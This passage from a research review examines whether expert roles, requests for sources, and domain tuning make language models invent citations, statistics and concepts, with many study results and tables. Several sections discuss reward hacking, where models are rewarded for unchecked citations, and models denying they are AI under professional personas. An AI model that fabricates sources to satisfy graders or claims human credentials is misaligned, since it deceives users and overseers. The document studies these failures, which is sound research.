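The effect of a role can also depend on the type of case. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that medical roles improved accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and reduced it by a similar amount in primary care. An average over both would show almost no effect. Earlier research also left the effect of roles unclear. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance and found that 15 tested only OpenAI models and some had no comparison without a role.

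Basil and colleagues' results are probably the safest guide for large commercial models, because the researchers repeated every question many times and compared several kinds of expert. Smaller open models may lose a few points. None of the three main studies tested a model from 2026, and newer models could respond differently to roles.

### Why accuracy does not measure invention

A multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers, so a model can pick the wrong drug but has no opportunity to invent one, or a clinical trial to support it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used some mathematics tasks without answer options, but the answers to these are mostly numbers or formulas, and a wrong number is an error rather than a fabrication.

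Ordinary accuracy scores also count a refusal as a wrong answer, which matters because roles can strongly affect how often a model refuses. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise.

Suppose a model that normally answers 60% of questions correctly starts refusing 42% of all questions, the rate for Gemini. If it is just as accurate on the rest, its score will fall to about 35%, even though it knows as much as before and gives fewer wrong answers. On a test with invented diseases, the same refusals would count in the model's favour.

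The role changed which questions Gemini declined without changing what the model had learned. If the role of an economist can make a model decline physics questions, the role of a physicist might make it less likely to decline them, including questions about particles that don't exist. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in the response criterion. Basil and colleagues did not test this, and a mismatched role could work differently from a matching one.

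*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 overestimated their performance when given expert roles and underestimated it when given lay roles, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A model that overestimates its accuracy might abstain less often. But estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer are different tasks, and a model may not use its confidence estimate when deciding.

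The accuracy studies are only indirect evidence about fabrication. They provide little sign that an expert role gives a model better access to facts, which was the main reason to hope that a role would reduce invention. A role could still reduce it in other ways, for example by making the model more cautious about its field.

### The closest test of invention

We know of no experiment that asks the same model for references with and without an expert role and then checks whether the references exist. We also know of none, in any field, that adds an expert role to questions about non-existent concepts. We may have missed one, because research on prompts appears quickly and uses several names for the same thing. Walters and Wilder checked references from a model in the role of an academic researcher, but all their prompts assigned that role, so they had no results without it for comparison.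 Jung and Gonen compared questions that presuppose a concept exists with questions that ask whether it does, but that comparison did not vary the role.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest substitute in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task, then rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role. For example, one request for code to predict sepsis appeared with and without the words "as a data scientist". They added the same constraints to both versions, such as a fixed number of sentences. A language model then played the user and continued each conversation, usually for five turns.

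Another language model scored the answers. For each measure, it answered three to seven yes-or-no questions, and the share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. The measure closest to fabrication, which Ji and colleagues call non-fabrication, penalises citations, studies, web addresses, statistics, names and quotations that an answer asserts without support. Nobody looked these details up, so the scoring model could penalise a true statistic that nothing in the conversation supported, or pass an invented one that seemed unremarkable.

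A higher score in the table means less unsupported detail. The last column comes from a separate test in which a judge model saw both answers and chose between them on the same measure.

| Model | Score without a role | Score with a role | Judge preferred the answer with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.63 | 4.51 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.70 | 4.62 | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4.73 | 4.74 | 30.1% |
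| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.78 | 4.75 | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | 4.93 | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.78 | 4.73 | no result |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | 4.64 | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.80 | 4.76 | 22.4% |

The role significantly lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and the two smallest Qwen models. It significantly raised GPT-5.4's score and made no clear difference to the two larger Qwen models. All these changes were small, and the largest fall was 0.12 points, in Qwen3.5 4B, whose score for expert depth rose by 0.99 points.

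Roles look much worse in the direct comparisons, where the judge preferred the answer with a role only 22% to 36% of the time. The two tests can disagree this much because most answers score close to 5 on the checklist, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A direct comparison also counts a trivial difference as much as a serious one, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

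The main judge, Qwen3.5 397B, was also one of the models tested, which could have skewed the scores. Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs of answers, and the effect on non-fabrication was still negative. Human raters agreed only moderately with the main judge on this measure, so Ji and colleagues treat the result as showing the direction of the effect, not its precise size.

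### The effect of longer answers

The fall in the non-fabrication score disappears when Ji and colleagues adjust for answer length. But length still matters if we want to know how many unsupported details an answer contains. As with citations, a role that doubles the number of details also doubles the expected number of unsupported ones, even if each detail is as reliable as before.

Adjusting for length removes this effect, although the role may cause the extra length. So for a given answer length, a role probably does not make a model's details much less reliable. The unadjusted result is more relevant to someone who has to check an answer before using it, and it suggests that a role makes most of the models' answers slightly harder to check.

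The additional details can also be real and useful. In the sepsis example, the answer without a role described a generic prediction method. When told to answer as a data scientist, the model named established techniques for handling rare cases and explaining predictions, and warned that giving large amounts of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2. But in an example about heart failure, a model asked to write a clinical guideline as a cardiologist added a fabricated reference.

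Ji and colleagues sorted 321 failures by Qwen3.5 397B in its assigned roles, which came from 7.3% of its answers. About a third were unsupported statistics, and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other entities. Studies and citations were less common. A percentage in the middle of a paragraph is easier to overlook than a reference, which a user may check because it looks checkable.

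Continuing the conversation affected the non-fabrication score more than the role did. For the four Qwen models, the score fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns. This is partly because the judge scored the whole conversation up to that point, so an unsupported claim in the first answer still counted in later turns. Models can also build on their earlier claims, so an invented detail is a bigger problem in a long consultation than in a single answer.

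Roles had a much larger effect on whether models followed instructions. In all eight models, the share of answers that satisfied every explicit constraint fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Length did not explain the drop. The constraints covered things a simple program can check, such as format, word count and required phrases. If roles also make models less likely to follow instructions such as "cite only papers you are confident exist", which Naser included in some requests, they could increase fabrication in a way that Ji and colleagues did not test. This is worth testing because people who assign a role often add such a warning.

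*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on what the extra text contains. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a role, with a plain role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with longer roles that software selected from a collection of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers on a five-point scale without being shown which prompt had produced them.

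The plain role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The best-chosen longer roles moved both scores further, to 3.92 for depth and 4.55 for clarity. Accuracy was 4.05 with or without the plain role, and about 4.0 with the longer roles.

Models given the longer roles also wrote substantially longer answers, often with more caveats, specialist terms and recommendations. These additions often made explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, harder to read without telling the reader much more. The caution and structure were more useful when the question asked for advice, particularly in medicine and psychology.

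We can't infer a higher fabrication rate from the longer answers alone. Using more specialist terms gives a model more chances to invent one, but Xiao and colleagues did not check the terms, and a judge model that scores accuracy from one to five could easily miss an invented term that sounds right. The added caveats might even reduce fabrication if they include more admissions of ignorance.

It is also unclear how much of the extra terminology came from the idea of expertise. Xiao and colleagues wrote the longer roles to encourage professional terminology, so the model was partly doing what they asked. The plain role better tests the effect of the word "experienced" or "expert" alone, and it changed depth and clarity less.

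### Models that claim human credentials

An expert role can also lead a model to describe a career it never had. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) examines 19,200 answers from 16 open models that were told they had human professional experience. Models that readily said they were AI under neutral instructions sometimes did so much less often when discussing their knowledge and expertise in a professional role. The difference varied by profession, even within the same model.

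A model's claim to have spent twenty years as a neurosurgeon meets the definition of fabrication, because that surgeon does not exist. But if the prompt supplied the twenty years, the model is repeating an invention rather than adding one, as chatbots did with bixonimania. Better evidence that roles cause invention would be a model adding its own details, such as a medical school or the title of a paper it had supposedly written. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* counts acknowledgements of being AI, not such additions, and a model could acknowledge being AI and still invent a reference.

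### When the user claims to be an expert

In several studies that seem relevant at first, the expert is the person asking, not the model. In *Wrong with Confidence*, for example, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless medical questions in four ways: with no introduction, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

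Answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a patient and 268 for either kind of expert. After allowing for differences between questions and models, Sadi and colleagues estimate that stating any identity lengthened answers by about 45%. The lengths for physicians and patients did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected experts and laypeople to be treated differently. The extra length seems to come from stating any identity, whether or not the user claims expertise.

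This result suggests that giving a model a role may lengthen its answers simply because any description of the speaker or listener makes it write more. If so, a carpenter's role would lengthen a medical answer as much as a cardiologist's. Ji and colleagues compared roles only with no role, so their experiment cannot distinguish this effect from an effect of relevant expertise.

Sadi and colleagues also predicted that models would give self-described experts fewer warnings. They tested this with 50 questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Anonymous users received a warning 90.8% of the time, physicians 94.4% and researchers 89.6%, and neither expert group differed significantly from the anonymous one. Self-described patients received a warning 99.2% of the time, but their introduction also mentioned a new prescription, which may itself have called for caution.

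In their largest experiment, which did not involve identities, they removed a necessary detail from 142 factual questions. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined only about a third of the time. When they answered, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions, and most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answering a question that has no clear subject resembles defining a non-existent term, and the models did it without any expert role. But they might have picked a different real chief and named his real tribe, which would be a wrong guess and not a fabrication. Sadi and colleagues did not count invented references or concepts.

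A model's accuracy can depend on whether the user's stated background is relevant to the question. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that models lost up to 55% of their original accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, when the background was unrelated. A relevant background increased accuracy for almost all the models. So a person who says "I am a cardiologist" before asking about the heart might get a more accurate answer.

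*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) checked whether scripts generated for construction safety contained hallucinated variables. The prompts came from a safety manager, a foreman or a construction worker. Hallucinated variables appeared in 87.3% of the scripts for workers and 82% of those for foremen. The odds were about 2.5 times as high for foremen as for safety managers, which implies a rate of roughly 65% for managers. The users with the most relevant expertise therefore had the lowest rate, the opposite of what we would expect if mentioning expertise always encouraged invention. This is weak evidence about giving the model an expert role, because the expertise was the user's. The managers' prompts may also have described the task more precisely, and an invented variable is different from an invented paper.

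Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, examined the related question of whether changing the prompt can make a model get wrong a question that it otherwise reliably answers correctly. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked those questions again with different introductions. One group of introductions used personas, but their example imitates a hesitant user asking for help, full of "um" and "kinda", and gives the model no expertise.

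With the persona introductions, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the trivia questions they had known from TriviaQA, and to 9% to 13% of the search queries they had known from Natural Questions. The rates were usually slightly lower when the introduction asked for truthful answers. Simhi and colleagues had kept only questions with six correct answers out of six, so accuracy could not rise, and some errors would probably have appeared even if the new wording had no effect.

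Simhi and colleagues checked that the models still had the knowledge. They adjusted the models' internal states in a direction associated with correct answers, which corrected 13% to 21% of these errors on TriviaQA but only 5% to 7% of the answers to questions the models had never got right. So a model can fail to produce a fact it has learned, and changing the prompt can sometimes be enough to cause this.

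The closest thing to an expert role in *HACK* is an introduction that begins "You are a knowledgeable assistant". It is one of ten realistic prompts that, as a group, had the lowest or tied-lowest error rate in five of six comparisons. But this introduction also tells the model not to speculate, and the group includes ordinary requests for help, so we can't attribute the result to the role. *HACK* also counts any answer that differs from the expected one as a hallucination, even if the model invented nothing. In one example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox, another real animal, when asked to be truthful.

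## Is the cause the expert role, or the request for sources that comes with it?

Many expert prompts, like those of Walters and Wilder, also ask for citations, depth or length. Any of these requests could lead a model to invent more references, even if the role had no effect.

To separate the effects, a researcher would need to compare four versions of a prompt: with the role, with the request for citations, with both and with neither. If adding the role to a prompt that already requests citations left the fabrication rate unchanged, the request would be the more likely cause. The role could also matter only in combination with the request, for example if a model told to act as a scholar gave ten citations instead of five. We know of no study that has compared all four versions, but Naboulsi tested the request in prompts that had no role.

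### Testing the request without a role

Naboulsi assembled 900 questions, divided equally among US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, a third are about well-known works, a third about obscure works cited fewer than 50 times, and a third about works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for the made-up titles and discarded any that closely resembled a real one.

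The twelve models come from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family includes a base model and a version saved after each of three stages of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone, and another added a request for at least two academic citations. A third asked for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. The last told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain a source existed.

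The request for a longer answer is a control. If asking for citations increases fabrication only by making the model write more, asking only for a longer answer should have the same effect.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before running any of the models, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Under the plan, software looked up each citation in databases and accepted those it found there, and a language model with web search rechecked the rest. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of the accepted citations by hand, 8 were fabricated. The language model then rechecked 6,852 more of them. Naboulsi reports the results both with this correction and under the original plan, and the difference is sometimes large.

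### The effect of asking for citations

In the post-trained models, the request for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Under the original plan, it rose from 31.7% to 57.2%. These are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between language models, but the raw shares, 39.5% and 68.9%, are similar.

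Asking for a longer answer raised the share only to about 45%, so asking for citations added 28.4 percentage points more than asking for length did. Under the original plan, the difference was 12.6 points. Asking for citations can therefore greatly increase fabrication without any expert role, and longer answers don't fully explain the increase.

The models also cited more works when asked to. Across all twelve, about two-thirds of the answers contained a citation with or without the request, but the average number of citations in those answers rose from about 1.3 to 2.2 with it. The share of those answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from about half to nearly four-fifths. If we treat the citations as independent, that rise corresponds to each one's chance of being fabricated increasing only from about 42% to 50%. This rough calculation suggests that most of the increase in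 answers with fabrications came from the larger number of citations, and a smaller part from the citations being less reliable.

The effect also depended on the question's topic. The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation, with base and post-trained models combined.

| Subject of the question | Question alone | Asked for citations | Asked for a longer answer | Told to admit uncertainty |
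|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The request for citations had the worst effect on the questions that should have been easiest, possibly because it asked for at least two. A model might correctly cite the well-known work the question was about, then invent another to reach two. Naboulsi doesn't report whether this happened, but it would be easy to test by asking for only one citation.

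Models fabricated more about non-existent works when asked for a longer answer than when asked for citations. A lawyer who asks for a detailed account of a case that never took place may therefore get an invented citation without asking for one. These figures include the base models, so we can't tell exactly how large the difference was in the models people normally use.

The experiment may understate the effect of asking for sources, because some of the questions already invited citations. Naboulsi describes the items on well-known works as asking for citations that exist. The experiment therefore probably compares questions that hint at a source with questions that explicitly ask for two.

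### Permission to be uncertain

Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication for all three types of question, most of all for non-existent works. It also reduced the share of answers containing a citation to 32%, compared with 68% for the question alone. Some of the missing citations may have been real. The instruction worked much better on some models than on others.

This prompt did not also ask for citations, so we can't tell from the result what happens when a user asks for two sources but allows the model to give none. Naser's prompts come closer to that situation. They asked for at least eight papers but only ones the model was confident existed, and the models still invented references. The confidence requirement may have reduced how many they invented, but Naser didn't test the same prompts without it. Asking for "up to eight papers" would at least remove the conflict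 between that requirement and the minimum of eight.

### Base models and commercial models

The request had the opposite effect on the three base models, where the share of answers with a fabricated citation fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models often fail to follow instructions, and these mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so the drop doesn't mean they were better at avoiding invented citations.

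Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Asking this base model for citations raised the share of its answers with fabrications from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as it would for a post-trained model. Naboulsi has no explanation for this. The developers may have included examples of questions and answers in the model's original training text, which would have taught it to follow requests before any official post-training. In the enlarged set, the rate for post-trained models still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%, so the main result did not depend on the original twelve models.

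In the main experiment with open models, asking for citations increased fabrication more than asking for a longer answer, but this may not hold for commercial models. In a pilot with a version of Claude Haiku, asking for a longer answer increased the odds of fabrication about sixfold, while asking for citations increased them less than threefold. Naboulsi tested no leading commercial model, and the open ones have at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect and the ranking of the two requests may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

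The rates are also uncertain. The study is a preprint by a single author, Naboulsi, who labelled all the hand-checked citations alone. Of 60 citations that the automatic checks had called fabricated, 48 were. Partway through the work, the language model used for checking also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, though Naboulsi found no clear sign that this affected some prompts more than others. An error rate of this size casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on whether fabrication rose, because the measured rise was 40 points.

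### The effect of post-training

The post-trained models fabricated far more citations than their base models. For questions about obscure works, Naboulsi estimates that the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. The table shows the share at each stage, across all questions and all four prompts. The last column gives the approximate share among answers that cited something, calculated from the other two columns.

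| Family and stage | Answers with a fabricated citation | Answers with any citation | Fabrication among answers that cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 3.3% | 5.3% | 62% |
| After example answers | 34.1% | 54.9% | 62% |
| After preference training | 49.4% | 76.1% | 64% |
| Final model | 48.9% | 76.3% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 9.4% | 21.3% | 44% |
| After example answers | 35.6% | 61.5% | 57% |
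| After preference training | 51.1% | 79.8% | 63% |
| Final model | 52.8% | 80.3% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 9.0% | 18.7% | 48% |
| After example answers | 28.5% | 66.6% | 42% |
| After preference training | 40.7% | 84.1% | 48% |
| Final model | 40.7% | 84.2% | 48% |

Most of the rise came from training on example answers, which added 20 to 31 percentage points. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage added almost nothing.

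In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, answers that contained citations were about as likely to include a fabricated one before post-training as after it. This share clearly rose only in the smaller Tülu 3. So post-training seems mainly to have made the models cite more often, without making their citations much less reliable. The comparison is imperfect because the base models rarely cited anything, and the questions on which they did may have been unusual. Readers still have more fabrications to find when a model cites more, but a developer who wants fewer fabrications would do better to teach the model when not to cite than to undo its post-training.

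### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a training measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture. If the people or programs grading a model's answers give higher scores to answers with sources but never look the sources up, an invented reference gets the same reward as a real one, and training does nothing to discourage it.

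A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. When a user asks for two citations, the model supplies two, even if it can't remember any suitable ones. The request for length separates the effect of demanding citations from the effect of demanding more words, but it doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because the demand for citations should have the larger effect under either one.

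Naboulsi reasoned that if reward hacking was the cause, fabrication should rise most steeply during post-training for obscure works. A model is unlikely to recall these works, but because they exist, an invented citation looks especially plausible. In the twelve models, the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones. Naboulsi had planned to test 23 models, and with only twelve the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the rise was, if anything, slightly less steep for obscure works. This is evidence against the prediction, but reward hacking could also produce a general habit of citing that doesn't depend on how obscure the subject is.

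In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would reward the behaviour. He trained a simple scoring program on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and the journals or courts looked. The program had no information on whether the cited works existed. It scored answers from the final version of OLMo 2 above those from the base model 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to about 52%, with nearly all the pairs tied. The higher scores therefore came from the number of citations, and their format and plausibility made almost no difference.

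This makes reward hacking plausible, but it doesn't show that the rewards used to train OLMo 2 or Tülu 3 worked the same way. The simpler explanation seems more likely, because most of the rise came from the stage in which models imitate example answers, where there is no reward to exploit. Rewards for unchecked citations could still have contributed to the smaller rise during preference training. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one rewarded for any citation and the other only for citations that exist.

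Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to detect fabricated citations from the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, meaning the numbers the model computes as it writes each citation. Given one fabricated and one real citation from questions it hadn't been trained on, the classifier picked out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's internal activity could therefore help flag invented references. But the classifier may be detecting something that merely accompanies fabrication, so the result doesn't show that the model represents those references as invented.

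Under both explanations, an expert role could increase fabrication even when the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for sources. If a model responds to "You are an academic researcher" by writing as researchers do, it may add citations that nobody asked for, so the role would work as an indirect request for sources. Counting the citations in answers with and without the role would show whether this happens. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this would explain only part of the fabrication, because unsupported statistics and names were more common than unsupported citations in the failures they examined.

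### What models do when nobody asks

In one condition, Naser's prompts twice told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that prompts cause models to fabricate citations and that models have no tendency of their own to do so. But the result only shows that the models could obey the instruction, not whether they would have fabricated citations if the prompts hadn't mentioned them.

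The software also applied a stricter test in this condition, counting a citation only if it found at least two of three things: an author with a year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. It would therefore have missed a passing mention such as "Smith (2020)".

The prompts that banned citations began by calling the model "a knowledgeable research expert", and this role evidently did not override the ban. This is only limited evidence about expert roles, because an explicit ban on citing is a much stronger instruction than most users give. The prompts that asked for citations called the model a research assistant, so the two sets of prompts differ in both role and request.

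A small study of medical chatbots better shows what happens with an ordinary question. In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six questions that a surgical patient might have, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). They asked each question once on its own and once with "Please provide references" added. The 108 answers contained 1,249 references.

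Five of the chatbots cited sources without being asked: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity. They gave more references when asked, and the average for Perplexity Research rose from 31 to 46 per answer. ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek cited nothing until asked, and all the fabricated references came from these four.

| Chatbot | References per answer without the request | References per answer with the request | Hallucinated with the request |
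|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 33.6% |

Sidhu and colleagues report that the request significantly increased the number of references for six chatbots and the quality for one, with no other significant differences. But for all four chatbots in the table, the number of fabricated references rose from zero when sources were requested. Their hallucination rates can't be compared with and without the request, because they gave no references without it.

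The figures for individual chatbots are imprecise because Grok 3 and the two DeepSeek versions each gave fewer than 30 references in total, and the researchers counted irrelevant references as hallucinated along with invented ones. The study still agrees with Naboulsi's result that a request for sources can lead a model to fabricate references in answers that would otherwise have none. It also shows that such requests don't always lead to fabrication. Perplexity, which fabricated none, looks up web pages before it answers, so it could copy references instead of inventing them. The other chatbots without fabrications may have done the same.

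### Asking for recent or wide-ranging sources

People who want an expert's answer often ask for the latest research. Naser asked models to cite papers from memory, requesting either the most important and influential papers on a topic or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models had higher hallucination rates when asked for recent advances, with increases ranging from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

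Naser's overall rates of invented references are 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones. These rates probably cover only the citations that models produced from memory. Naser doesn't state how many citations were compared, but if the two groups were equal in size, the reported statistical test would fit about 23,000, not all 69,557. The strict matching threshold makes both rates too high, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate.

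Naser's explanation is that models saw fewer mentions of recent papers in training, and that some papers appeared too late to be in the training data at all. An influential older paper has had years to be cited. This fits the evidence that models reproduce heavily cited papers more accurately.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found a similar effect with four other models. They asked for evidence on 144 topics. Every prompt requested citations, so the differences come from the wording of the request. The plain version asked for five citations. Another added a range of publication years, typically five years ending in 2025. A third asked for a literature survey divided into several approaches, with eight citations. The table shows the share of citations that the researchers' software could confirm.

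| Model | Plain request | Limited to recent years | Literature survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Some of the unconfirmed citations were real. The software put many of them in a separate "unresolved" group, and when the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but couldn't determine the other 15. The share that the software classified as fabricated is a more cautious measure. With the date limit, that share rose from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o. It rose only slightly for the two smaller models, which already fabricated citations often without the limit.

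The models nearly always kept to the date limit, with at most 2.7% of any model's citations falling outside the requested years, even though few of the citations could be confirmed. A model can meet the limit just by writing "2024" in a reference, which is much easier than producing a suitable paper from 2024. A user who checks only the dates would see nothing wrong.

Asking for a survey had mixed effects, so a request for breadth doesn't always increase the fabrication rate per citation. The share of Claude Sonnet's citations that were confirmed rose, perhaps because a broad survey let it cite famous papers that it could reproduce accurately. Qwen's confirmed share fell, and the share of its citations classified as fabricated rose from 44.2% to 54.7%. When Zhao and colleagues combined the survey request, the date limit and an instruction not to claim access to training documents, Claude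 Sonnet's confirmed share fell to 10.6% and GPT-4o's to 0.5%.

These differences are large enough to mislead anyone comparing expert prompts. A prompt that says "You are a leading cardiologist; summarise the latest research" may produce more invented references than a plain question about hearts because it includes the word "latest". A fair test of the expert role would require both prompts to ask for the same number of citations from the same years.

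### Citations already in the prompt

A prompt can also contain false references. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) present FalseCite, a dataset for measuring hallucinations that misleading or fabricated citations provoke. They report that models hallucinated more when a false claim came with a deceptive citation, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

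This differs from inventing a reference on request, because the model may only be repeating the user's error. But a person who adds half-remembered references to an expert prompt to make the answer more scholarly could make it less accurate.

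## Does tuning a model on a field's literature make it invent more?

Unlike a role prompt, domain tuning could teach a model which papers, diseases and legal doctrines exist. The few studies that compare tuned models with their parent models have mixed results. Science-tuned models scored lower than their parents when asked for references, but they gave fewer references, which may account for much of the difference. When asked about non-existent terms, one medical model and one legal model described them more often than their parents did, while another medical model did so much less often.

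Galactica, a language model that Meta trained mainly on research papers, textbooks and other scientific text, still invented references. Meta released a public demonstration in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after scientists shared convincing but false articles it had written, some with invented references. This is weak evidence about domain tuning, because Meta trained Galactica from scratch and there is no parent model to compare it with. ChatGPT, a general model released two weeks later, also invented many references. *Do No Harm?* (2026) reports that Galactica's answers varied much less than those of BioMistral, a version of Mistral tuned for medicine, but consistent answers can still be invented.

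### References from science-tuned models

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven science-tuned models with the models they were tuned from on 2,500 topics, 500 in each of five fields. The topics in engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, and the social and behavioural sciences came from survey papers with more than 100 citations. The arts and humanities topics came from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each model first wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on a topic, without naming any studies. A second prompt included that paragraph, asked for references to support it, and gave two examples of the format.

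The table shows each pair's CiteVal scores, which depend on both the share of a model's references that are real and the number of real references it gives. The parent's score comes first in each cell.

| Parent and science-tuned model | CiteVal | References per answer | Estimated share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar 8B | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 | 31% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM 7B | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 | 20% → 20% |
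| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM 14B | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 | 30% → 27% |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base 8B | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base 32B | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 | 31% → 22% |
| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu 7B | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 | too few references |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu 70B | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 | 30% → 30% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the other two. For an answer with n references, of which v (at most five) are real, CiteVal is 2v/(n + 5), so the share that are real, v/n, is CiteVal × (n + 5)/(2n). For Qwen3 8B, this gives 0.274 × 17.5/25, or 19%. The estimate assumes every answer has the model's average score and number of references. This probably makes the tuned models look slightly worse than they are, because their number of references varied more from answer to answer, and CiteVal tends to be lower when references are spread unevenly.

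CiteVal fell in all seven pairs, but so did the number of references. In three of the six pairs with an estimate, the share of real references barely changed. It fell by 3 or 4 percentage points in two others and by 9 points from Qwen3 32B to S1-Base 32B. By the same calculation, the tuned models gave fewer unconfirmed references per answer than their parents, except for SciLitLLM 14B, which gave about as many as its parent (roughly 4). S1-Base 8B gave about 5, compared with about 10 for Qwen3 8B, mainly because it gave half as many references in total.

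So these tuned models are less useful sources of references than the models they were tuned from, but it is much less certain that they invent more. The best evidence that they do comes from the two S1-Base models, which seem to give fewer and less reliable references than before tuning.

The software found no references in 304 of S1-Base 32B's 2,500 answers, compared with 3 of its parent's, and in 230 of SciLitLLM 7B's, compared with 1 of its parent's. Some of these answers may have been refusals, and others may have contained references that the software failed to recognise. CiteVal gives them all zero. Excluding them would raise SciLitLLM 7B's score from 0.212 to about 0.233, which closes more than half the gap with its parent. S1-Base 32B's score would rise only to about 0.263, still far below its parent's 0.373.

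The smaller Tulu pair is the least informative because both models often copied the two example references from the prompt instead of finding their own. The software ignored these copies, so the scores mostly reflect the models' failure to do the task.

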